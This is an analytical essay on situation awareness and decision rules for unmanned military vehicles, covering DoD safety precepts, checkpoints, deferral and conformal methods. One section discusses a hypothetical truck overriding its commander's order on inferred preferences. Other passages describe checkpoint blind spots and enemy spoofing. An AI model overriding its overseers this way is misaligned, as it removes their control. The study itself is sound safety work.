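The supply truck shows why the direction is plausible. Somebody always needs information about the road, but the truck has to collect more of it from one control mode to the next. Under remote control in the guide's sense, the operator stands within sight of the truck and watches the road directly, so the truck doesn't need to report anything about it. In teleoperation, the truck must send video. Once it steers itself between waypoints, it must measure where the obstacles are, and if nobody is watching, it must also work out what the jerrycans mean.

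The word "exponential" is harder to defend. A quantity grows exponentially when each equal step in something else multiplies it by the same factor. The chart has four named modes with no measured distance between them, so there are no equal steps to compare. The Department of Defense also conceded that it had no quantifiable data on how many vehicles one person could operate or when the information would overwhelm them. Hew's land mine, with unlimited autonomy and one bit of awareness, is a counterexample to any general law, although a mine does not need to "fully understand the tactical environment", which is the purpose described in the guide.

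If *n* yes-or-no facts matter when an unmanned truck reaches a crossing (whether someone is on the verge, whether the link is up, whether the load has shifted), there are 2ⁿ possible situations, or 1,048,576 for 20 facts. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a briefing on the guide's revision, Robert Alex (2018) gave this "state-space explosion" as one reason testing becomes so much harder as autonomy increases. But the truck can identify its situation by determining just those 20 facts. Each additional fact doubles the number of situations testers face but gives the truck only one more fact to determine.

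### Information, intelligence and method of control

The 2007 guide uses Endsley's three levels as its working definition of situational awareness. Because practitioners interpret "adequate" awareness in many ways, the guide adds a set of terms to define it more precisely: information, intelligence and method of control (I2C).

*Information* is the knowledge or data that safe operation requires. *Intelligence* is the vehicle's own capacity to acquire, comprehend and apply information. *Method of control* is how an operator directs the vehicle. It depends on the mode of control, how much authority the controller has (from receiving pictures second-hand to running everything, including launch and recovery), and the level at which the controller intervenes, which may be a single actuator or a whole group of vehicles. These definitions clearly include perception and comprehension, but not projection,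 which is Endsley's Level 3.

Two precepts apply the idea. Under operational safety precept 1 (OSP-1), the controlling entity "should have adequate mission information to support safe operations". This information covers the mission's objectives, the rules of engagement, intelligence, the weather and the vehicle's health. Under design safety precept 3 (DSP-3), designers "shall" make the vehicle provide I2C to support safe operations. The choice between "should" and "shall" reflects the safety community's level of concern, so the stronger word, "shall", applies to the vehicle's design.

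The appendix illustrates DSP-3 with three accidents or near-accidents:

- During a test with two ground vehicles, a controller steered one vehicle while unknowingly watching video from the other.
- A pilot with a handheld controller turned an unmanned aircraft round to land it. Left and right on the joysticks were now reversed from the pilot's point of view, and the aircraft crashed into a pond.
- An unmanned aircraft landed successfully, then accelerated towards a taxi speed of 130 knots (240 kilometres an hour), ran off the runway and suffered extensive damage. Automated planning had put the speed into the mission plan, and the operator could not read the plan because it was in hexadecimal code.

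Each is mainly a failure of the operator's awareness. In the first case, the vehicle could have perceived its own surroundings perfectly and still obeyed commands based on another vehicle's view. The pilot at the pond needed better controls. The machine's own awareness would clearly have helped only on the runway, where simple software could have compared the planned speed with the turn ahead. A design note in the same table better supports the case for machine awareness. It calls for vehicles to distinguish obstacles from people and gives the example of a wounded soldier lying nearby.

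A separate study checked the precepts against existing policy through interviews and a review of more than 115 documents, and found no counterpart for twelve of them. It put DSP-3 in a separate category, as the only precept the reviewers did not map to policy. The study's appendix table explains that earlier policy had not addressed DSP-3 because it is unique to unmanned systems. OSP-1 had at least implicit support in documents from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The services already expected the people in control to be well informed, but designing a vehicle to supply that information, and to have the intelligence to use it, was new. This shows a gap in the rules, but not how many accidents the gap had caused.

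### What became of DSP-3

By 2018 a team was revising the guide. Alex listed six critical gaps in the 2007 text: missing definitions, weak provision for human control, vehicles whose autonomy can change after delivery, fail-safe behaviour, the testing of autonomous functions, and artificial intelligence. Situation awareness was not on the list, and by then the draft of DSP-3 no longer referred to I2C. The final version of DSP-3 appeared in the 2021 guide.

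| | 2007 guide | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety precepts | 30 | 36 |
| Mishaps listed | 9 | 5, as examples |
| Inadequate situational awareness | One of 18 safety concerns | One of 13 safety concerns, beside 4 about performance |
| What DSP-3 asks the vehicle to provide | Information, intelligence and method of control | Command and control |
| Glossary definition of situational awareness | Endsley's three levels | None |
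| Who should have adequate mission information (OSP-1) | The controlling entity, human or machine | The control entity, human or software |

The new wording is weaker on awareness. A truck with an excellent command link but no ability to comprehend a crossing would satisfy "command and control" but not the older "intelligence". The new version also omits the three accidents, but much of the substance remains in the appendix. The table for DSP-3 still describes its scope as "operational situational awareness" together with feedback from the controls. It still calls for enough onboard processing to suit the method of control, and for vehicles that can tell people from obstacles.

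In another table, the Department of Defense lists "loss of platform situational awareness" among the dangers designers should guard against. This is the clearest reference in either guide to the vehicle's own awareness. The examples are failed or degraded sensors, damage detection and reporting, and loss of power, so they mostly concern the vehicle's condition rather than its surroundings.

The wording of OSP-1 barely changed, but its table became longer. Adequate information now includes the vehicle's position, its distance from other systems, the state of its sensors and any known anomalies. One example is having enough time to regain control of a ground vehicle after civilians stray into a robotic convoy. If an operator needs eight seconds to take over a supply truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour, the truck travels 80 metres before the operator has control. The warning has to come while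 the people are still more than 80 metres away, so something on the truck must detect them early and identify them as important.

Neither guide directly requires the vehicle to be aware of its situation in all three of Endsley's senses. OSP-1 applies to whoever or whatever is in control. When an operator is in control, it calls for the operator to be informed and for the vehicle to keep them informed. A commander may instead authorise software as the control entity, and the precept then calls for the software to be informed. The 2021 guide also calls for the commander to have enough awareness and time to take the authority back. During autonomous operation, both the machine and a human therefore need a picture of the situation, and the two pictures may differ. The 2007 guide came closer to considering the two together, with a design note that human and machine processing abilities should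 be compatible.

The demand for machine awareness is thus an inference from OSP-1 and the definition of a control entity. The inference is sound, but it has less authority than an explicit precept would. Even an explicit precept would not be absolute, because a programme may depart from any precept if it documents its reasons and the proper authority accepts the added risk. A truck could therefore enter service despite falling short on awareness.

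### Checking the plan before the vehicle acts

The 2021 guide's main answer to unpredictable software is *bounding* autonomous functions, which means limiting how long they run, where they run and how sharply they may manoeuvre the vehicle, with human approval or oversight where feasible. Engineers normally analyse safety-related code in more depth when a fault would be more dangerous. The Department of Defense recommends these limits because it expects such analysis to become insufficient for autonomous functions. Software that learns, for example, may have no specification to check it against.

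A *deterministic checkpoint* enforces the bounds. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it much easier to verify. The checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, receives its plan, tests the plan against the bounds and authorises it only if it passes. In a semi-autonomous vehicle, the checkpoint sends the plan and the test result to an operator, who decides whether to authorise the plan. The guide also counts a human reviewer as a deterministic checkpoint, although human judgement is not deterministic in this sense.

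Suppose the truck's route-planning software, which learned from examples, proposes taking the mountain track at 10 metres a second. The checkpoint can confirm that the track lies within the permitted area and that the journey will end before the permission expires. It can also check the sideways acceleration in each bend, which is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the bend. A bend with a 20-metre radius gives 5 metres per second squared. If the engineers have set a limit of 3 to prevent a rollover, the checkpoint rejects the plan. It would accept the same bend at up to √(3 × 20), or about 7.7 metres a second. The guide's examples include such stability checks, which run on a different processor from the navigation software.

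Alex's reason for keeping the checking software separate is that autonomous functions may produce novel solutions, which may add hazards and reduce trust if they have no independent bounds. The checking software needs only a few measurements and a rule, not information about how the planner reached its answer.

The checkpoint's simplicity is also its weakness, because driving at a child on the track breaks no limit on area, duration or sideways acceleration. Engineers could add a rule against driving at people, but the checkpoint would then need data on where people are, probably from the same kind of learned software it was meant to contain. If that software mistakes a child for a post, the checkpoint will approve a plan to drive close past the child. A separate distance sensor that triggers the brakes for anything solid would help, but the vehicle would also stop for tall grass.

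The 2021 guide also describes a safeguard for learned behaviour that resembles a request for guidance. Engineers set confidence boundaries for the software, and the system rejects any option outside them and can hand the decision back to a human. This works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated and the radio link is working.

### Barriers or risk assessment on the move

These provisions combine two strategies that *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (Wardziński, 2008) distinguishes for autonomous vehicles in general. One is to identify hazardous sequences of events in advance and build a barrier against each. The other is *dynamic risk assessment*, in which the vehicle assesses the risk of each currently available action and selects the safest.

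Engineers can make a case for safety by listing the hazards, identifying a barrier for each and testing that it works. The case depends on the list being complete. The 2021 guide gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and entered its preset safe state, as intended, but then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. In a more successful example, a ground vehicle that has lost its command signal heads for a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. This response is still a barrier chosen in advance, but limited perception makes the vehicle less likely to back over someone.

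Dynamic risk assessment could in principle deal with combinations that nobody listed. If the truck lost its link among the refugees, it would compare stopping, carrying on and turning back by estimating how likely each is to hurt someone and how badly. To do this, the truck must understand its situation and predict how it may develop. This is the clearest reason in the safety literature for giving the machine all three levels of awareness.

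The drawback is that the case for safety now rests on the vehicle's estimates. Engineers must show that these are good enough in situations they did not foresee, with information that may be uncertain or incomplete, and they cannot do this with a checklist. Selecting "the safest action" also requires some allowance for the mission, since the safest action for a supply truck is often to stay in the depot, which would leave the post without water.

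The choice of strategy mainly determines how much awareness a vehicle needs. *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* starts from the requirement that the control system perceive its surroundings and react to what others do, whichever strategy its designers choose. A barrier such as an automatic brake needs little more than perception, but a vehicle that has to weigh one danger against another also needs to maintain its awareness and predict what will happen.

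### Limits in place of awareness

Confining an unmanned truck to a fenced road at walking pace is cheaper than giving it situation awareness. It is also good system safety practice, which ranks removing a hazard above adding a device to manage it. The example shows that not every unmanned system needs situation awareness, because the fence and the low speed replace the protection a crew would have provided.

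But restricting where the truck operates works only while the area stays as the commander expected. Someone has to keep the road closed, notice if families break through the fence, and be able to stop the truck. This relies on guards, instead of the vehicle, for situation awareness. That is sensible in a depot, but near a front line there may be no guards to spare, and the radio link they would use to stop the truck may be down.

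Time limits are a simple substitute for situation awareness because they require only a clock. The 2021 guide recommends that an operator's approval of a target expire after a period that suits the mission, and that designers consider a time of validity for safety-related commands. The truck's permission to use the road could expire in the same way. Suppose that something important changes on the road at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that the commander's picture is out of date after *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/4), which is about 12 per cent after half an hour and 78 per cent after six hours. Requiring the truck to renew its permission every half hour would therefore avoid most of the danger of acting at noon on an order given at dawn.

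The case for machine awareness now rests on the remaining 12 per cent. A commander can reduce that share by granting shorter permissions, but each renewal needs a working link, and a truck that stops because it has no link may be stranded in the open. If the families reach the road 20 minutes after the commander cleared it, the permission is still valid, and the truck will stop only if something detects them.

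## Decision models for acting, asking and refusing

Detecting people on the road doesn't settle what the truck should do. Its software will rarely be certain, and the truck cannot stop for every doubtful shape. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives each outcome a payoff, weights the payoffs by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the action with the highest average. Carrying out the order, requesting guidance and refusing become three options in one calculation. Awareness enters the calculation as a probability. (Whether a machine should have permission to refuse at all is a separate argument.)

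### Three options and two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the road ahead is clear, as estimated by the truck's software. The payoffs here are invented. Proceeding is worth +10 if the road is clear and −100 if it is not. Stopping, which counts as refusal, is worth 0 either way. Asking costs 2 for the delay and the commander's attention, and the commander, once briefed, decides correctly 95 per cent of the time. The expected payoffs are:

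- Proceed: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100
- Stop: 0
- Ask: 0.95 × 10*p* − 0.05 × 100(1 − *p*) − 2 = 14.5*p* − 7

The second term for asking covers the cases in which people are on the road and the commander wrongly sends the truck on. Asking beats stopping once *p* passes 7/14.5, or about 0.48. Proceeding beats asking only once *p* passes 93/95.5, or about 0.97. The truck should therefore stop below 0.48, ask between 0.48 and 0.97, and proceed above that. Changing one invented figure at a time moves the thresholds a long way:

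| Change to the example | Stop if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Proceed if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Delay raises the cost of asking to 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Commander is right 80% of the time | 0.79 | 0.79 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Proceeding when people are there costs 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.997 | 0.997 |
| No radio link | 0.91 | never | 0.91 |

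A slow link can be almost as bad as no link, because delay raises the penalty for asking. At a penalty of 8, asking is worthwhile over only a very narrow range of *p*. Even at a penalty of 2, asking is not worthwhile at any value of *p* if the commander is right less than 61 per cent of the time.

At *p* = 0.97, asking is still slightly better than acting (7.1 against 6.7), even though the truck is more likely to be right than the commander, because a commander who wrongly halts the truck forfeits 10, while one who catches people on the road saves 100. A simpler rule works if all mistakes are equally bad. An appendix to *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised AI assistants, proves that an agent should then ask whenever its own chance of error exceeds the adviser's chance of error plus the penalty for asking. The proof requires an adviser who errs equally often in both directions.

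The same invented figures can be used to calculate the value of awareness. Suppose nine crossings in ten are clear and the truck cannot tell which, so *p* = 0.9 at each one. It asks every time and earns 6.05 per crossing on average. A truck with perfect awareness would drive through the nine clear crossings, stop at the tenth and earn 9 on average, so awareness adds 2.95 per crossing. If the link is down, the unaware truck's best option is to stop every time and earn 0, while the aware truck still earns 9, so awareness adds about three times as much. Whatever figures are used, losing the link can't make perfect awareness less valuable, because a truck that knows whether the crossing is clear never needs to ask, and a truck that doesn't know can't do better by losing the option.

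The truck can also look again. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes software agents that choose among acting, asking the user and gathering evidence about the world, depending on where the missing information lies. A commander can explain what an order meant but may not know what is behind a parked van. If the truck could slow down for a second look that is right 90 per cent of the time and lowers its payoff by 1, its average payoff with the link down would be 6.1 per crossing instead of 0.

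### The price of false confidence

These thresholds are only as reliable as *p*. Suppose the software reports 0.98 in situations where the road is clear only 90 per cent of the time. At 0.98, the expected value is 7.8 for proceeding and 7.2 for asking, so the truck proceeds. At the true rate, proceeding averages −1 and asking 6.05. The software's overconfidence therefore lowers the average result by about 7 per crossing, more than three times the penalty for asking a question.

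The opposite error is much cheaper. A truck that reports 0.90 when the truth is 0.98 asks needlessly and gives up about 0.6. And if the software reports 0.6 when the truth is 0.8, nothing is lost, because the truck asks in either case. So calibration matters most close to the thresholds, particularly the upper one, and a good average score for calibration could hide a dangerous fault there. (How engineers estimate *p* in the first place is a matter for prototypes and tests.)

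The closest published counterpart to the truck's calculation is recent. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a decision rule for robots that take instructions through a language model. The rule distinguishes four kinds of instruction: clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. An operator states what each mistake costs. In Derner's example, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4 and asking about a clear one costs 1. The thresholds then follow by algebra, as they do for the truck. The robot carries out the instruction only if

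*p*(clear) > 5*p*(ambiguous) + 2*p*(infeasible) + 18*p*(unsafe).

The 18 is the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction (20) minus the cost of asking about it (2). If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts when *p*(clear) is above 18/19 (about 95 per cent), refuses when it is below 40 per cent, and asks in between.

Derner fitted the rule on 432 labelled household instructions, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, two new robot settings and an outside benchmark. In the household tests, the rule's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 when the models decided directly. The system using it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted person insisted after the system asked a question. It was also more cautious with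 clear household instructions, carrying out only 72 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent for a plain prompt.

A simpler version of the rule shows how calibration can fail in a new setting. It asked the model ten times what kind of instruction it had been given and counted the votes. These were usually unanimous, so calibration mostly meant deciding how much to doubt a unanimous vote. For one model, 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" votes on household tests were wrong, so caution made sense. In the new settings all 42 such votes were right, but the unchanged rule still asked for clarification every time. A supply truck could make the opposite error, acting when it should ask, if engineers calibrated its confidence on quiet roads where "clear" is nearly always right.

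Derner's tests used written scenes and instructions rather than moving robots, and many of these were drafted with an AI model and checked by one person. In the new settings, two simpler rules fitted on the same data did about as well as the full rule. The study is therefore better evidence for setting explicit thresholds on a measured confidence than for this particular design. An earlier benchmark, *When Robots Say No* (2025), also assigned penalties to complying, clarifying and refusing, but Derner notes that it used a numerical simulation without language.

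### When no answer comes back

The truck's calculation assumes that the commander always replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) deals with people who might not. It proposes a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers. For example, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides for itself. Another action, D, changes the arrangements to allow more time, for instance by postponing a meeting.

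They learned the need for this from Electric Elves, a system that gave researchers at the University of Southern California software assistants to reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer them for talks. The first version learned from each user when to make a decision itself and when to hand it to the user. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, which caused new problems. One assistant ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because each delay was reasonable on its own.

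The replacement compared whole strategies. While one party has control, the expected value of a strategy is

∫ *P*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) the expected quality of that decision and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until then. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave −277 for waiting indefinitely, 14.8 for the assistant deciding alone and 41.9 for asking first and then taking the decision back.

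According to their first lemma, the agent should take control back if the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of a human decision over its own. In the truck example, again with invented figures, suppose *p* is 0.9 and a reply comes at random, after four minutes on average. A reply is worth 8.05 (the earlier 6.05 plus the cost of 2 already incurred by asking), so each minute of waiting gains about 2. If standing in the open has a constant cost of 1 per minute, the truck should wait until a reply comes. If the constant cost is 3, it should never have asked. But suppose the cost per minute starts at zero and rises by 0.5 every minute, because a stationary truck gets easier to find. The cost then matches the gain after four minutes, so the best strategy is H(4)A. If no reply has come by then, the truck should make its own best choice, which at *p* = 0.9 is to refuse and withdraw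 to cover. Waiting costs and missed replies reduce the value of asking from 6.05 to about 1.

A D action for the truck might be to pull off behind a wall before asking. Scerri and colleagues found that buying time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the truck barely needs the extra time if a reply is very likely and wastes it if a reply is very unlikely. They also found, unexpectedly, that their assistants asked most often when changing a meeting would be moderately disruptive. An assistant could safely decide alone when a change would cause little disruption, and could safely decide against a change that would cause a lot. Higher stakes therefore may not always lead to more questions.

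About ten people used Electric Elves over seven months in 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change of method, the assistants never repeated their earlier serious mistakes. Few of the other models in this field have been deployed, though the worst outcome in this deployment was a cancelled meeting. The model also assumed that a user who replied was right.

### Deferring to the better judge

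A separate line of research, *learning to defer*, concerns who should decide a given case. In its review of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deferral, which hands over the decision, from clarification, in which the machine seeks information but keeps the decision. Older methods let a machine decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handled it next. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) instead trained the machine to improve the results of the whole system, including a human who may be flawed.

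Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the machine should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's own best guess. The decision therefore depends on the expert's accuracy as well as the machine's confidence. A truck that is 70 per cent sure what a thermal image shows should decide for itself if operators get such images right 60 per cent of the time, but even at 90 per cent it should defer to an operator who gets them right 95 per cent of the time. When penalties are unequal, the rule compares totals. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert's total is a consultation fee plus the expected loss from mistakes, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest total.

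The expert may also have information that the machine lacks, as when a commander has heard that the village is evacuating but the truck's cameras cannot show it. The truck can still learn from past decisions which kinds of cases the commander tends to handle better. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the machine's judgement and its deferral rule together. A small model trained to handle every crossing may be mediocre at all of them. It would be more useful if it specialised in night crossings, where operators see badly, and left crowded daytime scenes to people.

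The models described so far treat the human's accuracy as fixed, an assumption that work from 2026 has begun to drop. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), simulated experts improve with practice and then tire, so every question affects the value of later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for asking a question depend on how many cases are already waiting for review. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that systems that defer to people tend to refer the rarer kinds of case disproportionately, so people see a skewed set of similar cases, which may make them less accurate.

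One commander with twenty trucks could meet all three problems in an afternoon. If fatigue cut the commander's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, the value of asking at *p* = 0.9 would fall from 6.05 to 3.2. If a queue then raised the penalty for asking from 2 to 8, asking would be worse than stopping. A truck still using the original thresholds would keep sending questions that were not worth asking.

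The commander's accuracy also depends on the information the machine provides. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies a setup where the human always decides and the machine chooses what information to show. If a truck sends a sharp picture of the stones but crops out the people with jerrycans, the commander will judge the situation less accurately. Machine awareness therefore matters even when a human makes every decision, because the machine has to recognise what the human needs to see.

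### Asking when more than one option survives

The rules so far depend on a trustworthy probability. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, can guarantee a success rate without one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes several possible next actions and gives a confidence for each.
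2. Beforehand, engineers run the model on a few hundred sample situations with known answers. For each, they record a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and find the score that about 1 − ε of the samples do not exceed. Call it *q*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. If one action survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

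With 400 samples and ε = 0.15, the basic method takes *q* from the 341st lowest score. Suppose this is 0.7, so the truck keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its model gives 0.55 to driving on, 0.35 to waiting and 0.10 to turning back, the truck keeps the first two actions and asks. If the model gives 0.80 to driving on, the other two actions share the remaining 0.20, so the truck keeps only driving on and does it.

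The correct action is guaranteed to be among those remaining in at least 85 per cent of new situations. If the person then always picks correctly, the robot succeeds at least that often. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but with a poor model more actions remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they switched to GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters. The system still met its 85 per cent target, but it sought help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

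With a target of 75 per cent, KnowNo completed 74 per cent of tasks on a real robot arm sorting toy food, compared with 38 per cent without help. It asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. In a kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry the action out.

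The meaning of the percentage is a more serious problem for a military vehicle, because the guarantee is an average over all situations. If the truck asks for help at 60 of 100 crossings, gets the right answer each time, and fails 15 times in all, every failure could fall among the 40 crossings where it didn't ask. It would then fail at 37.5 per cent of the crossings it handled without human help. The method also counts a needless stop and a collision as one failure each. Derner prefers calibrated probabilities partly for this reason, since an operator can combine them with any weighting of the outcomes.

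The guarantee also requires new situations to be *exchangeable* with the samples, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Samples from a training ground in spring are not exchangeable with situations on a shelled road in November. A robot's own actions also change what it meets next. KnowNo handles this within a task by scoring each sample sequence by its least confident correct step. But if engineers later change how the system behaves, the guarantee may no longer hold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to correct for this.

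Newer methods allow for some change in conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a version whose guarantee holds for any new conditions within a stated statistical distance of the old ones. Somebody has to choose that distance, and in a war it is probably hardest to estimate at the times when it matters most. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that the difficulty of measuring such changes has held back practical use, particularly with complex data such as images.

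### The order and what the commander wants

Unlike the models above, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers whether an order is a good guide to what its giver wants. It models a human and a robot who share the same goals, but only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. At every step the human gives an order, and the robot learns something from it about the human's preferences, then either follows the order or does something else. The human makes mistakes, but is more likely to give better orders than worse ones.

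They define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

Δ = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(human's order)],

where *R* is the reward by the human's own standards and E denotes an average. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of exactly zero. A robot that infers the human's preferences correctly from the evidence, and acts on its best estimate, never does worse on average. It does better unless the human's orders are always the best ones. The gain comes only from the occasions on which the robot disobeys.

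Suppose the commander has consistently accepted delays to keep trucks away from crowds, but today orders a truck to take the village road, where a crowd has gathered. A truck built on this model would infer that the order was a mistake and take the mountain track instead, which is an example of machine override. Because the model doesn't include the option of asking the commander, it overstates the case for disobedience when the truck could easily ask.

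The result can reverse when the robot's model of the human leaves something out. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, and removed some of the features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could serve the human worse than a blindly obedient robot would. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it kept an advantage over blind obedience. If the truck's model covers time, fuel and crowds but not exposure to enemy observers, the truck will treat an order to take a slow valley route as a mistake and drive along a ridge in full view instead.

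They propose a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and records whether it would have chosen the same actions after seeing only one order. With a sound model and one of their simpler methods of inference, its choices should nearly always match the orders. If they often differ, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The check improved results in simulation. They advise aiming for robots that judge when to obey, but "in the meantime" making sure that robots err on the side of obedience.

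This is the strongest formal argument for caution about machines that second-guess commanders, although the same paper proves that such machines can do better. The human in its model knows the facts but sometimes chooses the wrong action. The commander who gave the dawn order made no such mistake, because the road changed afterwards. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which the human and the machine have different information. If both are rational and share the same goal, and one has all the information the other has, that one can be left to decide. Usually neither the truck nor its commander has all of the other's information, because the truck's sensors have detected the families and the commander has read the intelligence reports.

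### Enemies, disputed values and unlisted dangers

Every model here treats *p* as a fact about the world that the vehicle estimates more or less well, but an enemy can manipulate it. Hiding a barrier under dust pushes *p* above 0.97, and the truck drives into the barrier. Cardboard figures by the roadside push *p* below 0.48 and stop a convoy at almost no cost. Without jamming any radios, an enemy could also keep *p* between those thresholds, so that every truck sends questions until the commander's queue is too long for asking to be useful. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports that deliberate attacks significantly degraded existing deferral systems, and proposes a more robust method. Good calibration on past data gives little protection against such attacks, because the enemy chooses the next case after studying how the vehicle responds.

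The payoffs are also open to dispute. A penalty of 100 for driving at people treats one such event as equal in size to the benefit of ten successful deliveries. The commander of a starving post, a villager and a military lawyer would probably choose different figures. If the estimated probability that the road is clear is 98 per cent, the truck should proceed when the penalty is 100 but ask when it is 1,000. Derner describes his figures as a stated preference and hasn't yet asked operators for theirs. Better sensors can't resolve this disagreement, but writing the figures down at least shows people what they disagree about.

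Some people will refuse to weigh deliveries against lives at all and will want an absolute prohibition. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions or outcomes, and the software then looked for the best remaining strategy. This works well for a rule such as "never reschedule a meeting to lunchtime", but they defined a forbidden outcome as one that must have zero probability, and their method also rules out any earlier action that might lead to it. A truck forbidden to hit anyone could therefore never leave the depot, because driving always carries some risk of hitting someone. In practice, a usable prohibition has to apply to something the truck controls, such as its speed near a detected person, or tolerate a small probability of the forbidden outcome, which again requires weighing deliveries against lives.

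Finally, the truck's calculation has only two possible states, clear and not clear. The software can be perfectly calibrated about people on the road and still assign no probability to other possibilities, such as the bridge beyond the village being too weak for the load or the post having surrendered. KnowNo partly addresses this with an extra answer, which means that the right action is not on the list. That answer helps only if the language model has information that favors it. If the truck cannot observe any difference between a sound bridge and a weak one, *p* stays at 0.99 and the truck drives on without asking.

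## Prototypes and tests of machine awareness

A figure such as "99 per cent likely to be clear" comes at the end of a chain of hardware and software. Tracking software turns sensor measurements into objects with positions and speeds, other software labels the objects and relates them to one another, and a forecasting program predicts their future states. The chain matches Endsley's three levels closely enough that engineers can build and test each level separately, although an error at one level usually causes errors at the levels after it.

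### Perception: measuring and tracking

The supply truck might carry ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software groups the pixels and points from these sensors into detections several times a second, then links the detections over time into tracks.

A common tracking method, the Kalman filter, alternates between forecasting and correcting. Suppose the filter forecasts that a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre, and the radar then measures 22 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. The filter weights each figure by the inverse square of its error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the measurement. The new estimate is 20.4 metres with a typical error of about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than the error of either figure alone.

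If the pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the measurements stop. A good tracker keeps the person in the truck's model of its surroundings, somewhere behind the van, with growing uncertainty about their position, while a poor one deletes the track after a second or two, and the truck's software then treats the road as clear.

False data are harder to deal with than missing data. The filter can reject a measurement that is too far from its forecast. In the example, a cut-off of three standard deviations would be about 6.7 metres. A similar check protects the truck's estimate of its own position. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals that shift this estimate by 200 metres in one second, the software can easily detect the error, because the wheels have turned only far enough for 10 metres. But if the enemy shifts the estimate by 0.2 metres a second, each step stays within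 the tolerance, and after 500 seconds the estimate is wrong by 100 metres. Wheel sensors accurate to 1 per cent would be at most 50 metres out over the same 5 kilometres, so they could expose the attack, but only if the software compares the two records over minutes as well as seconds.

### Comprehension: from tracks to a labelled scene

The next task is to interpret what the tracked objects are doing and how they relate to each other. Engineers often store the result as a graph, in which each object is a node and each relation is a link. For example, the links might record that a person *carries* a jerrycan and *walks towards* a tap, and that the tap is *across* the road. From these links the software can infer that the person intends to cross.

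Designers usually combine several sensors to make the labels more reliable, but the benefit depends on whether the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a thermal camera each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss one person in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in dense fog that blinds both, both will miss about one person in 200, which is 50 times as many.

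Learned software may also rely on the wrong feature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever its vision software detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape, because red was enough to identify stop signs in training. Such a vehicle could pass every test that used real stop signs.

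Current research tries to avoid fixed lists of labels by using vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) give such a model a description of ground that a rover can cross, and the model scores every pixel of a single camera image. Their software projects the scores onto the ground, adapts them to the vehicle and treats them as a map of suitable speeds, which a planner uses to find the quickest route. The method needs no task-specific training or stored map, and the camera is its only sensor for the surroundings. They tested it on a real rover, indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 computer-generated terrains.

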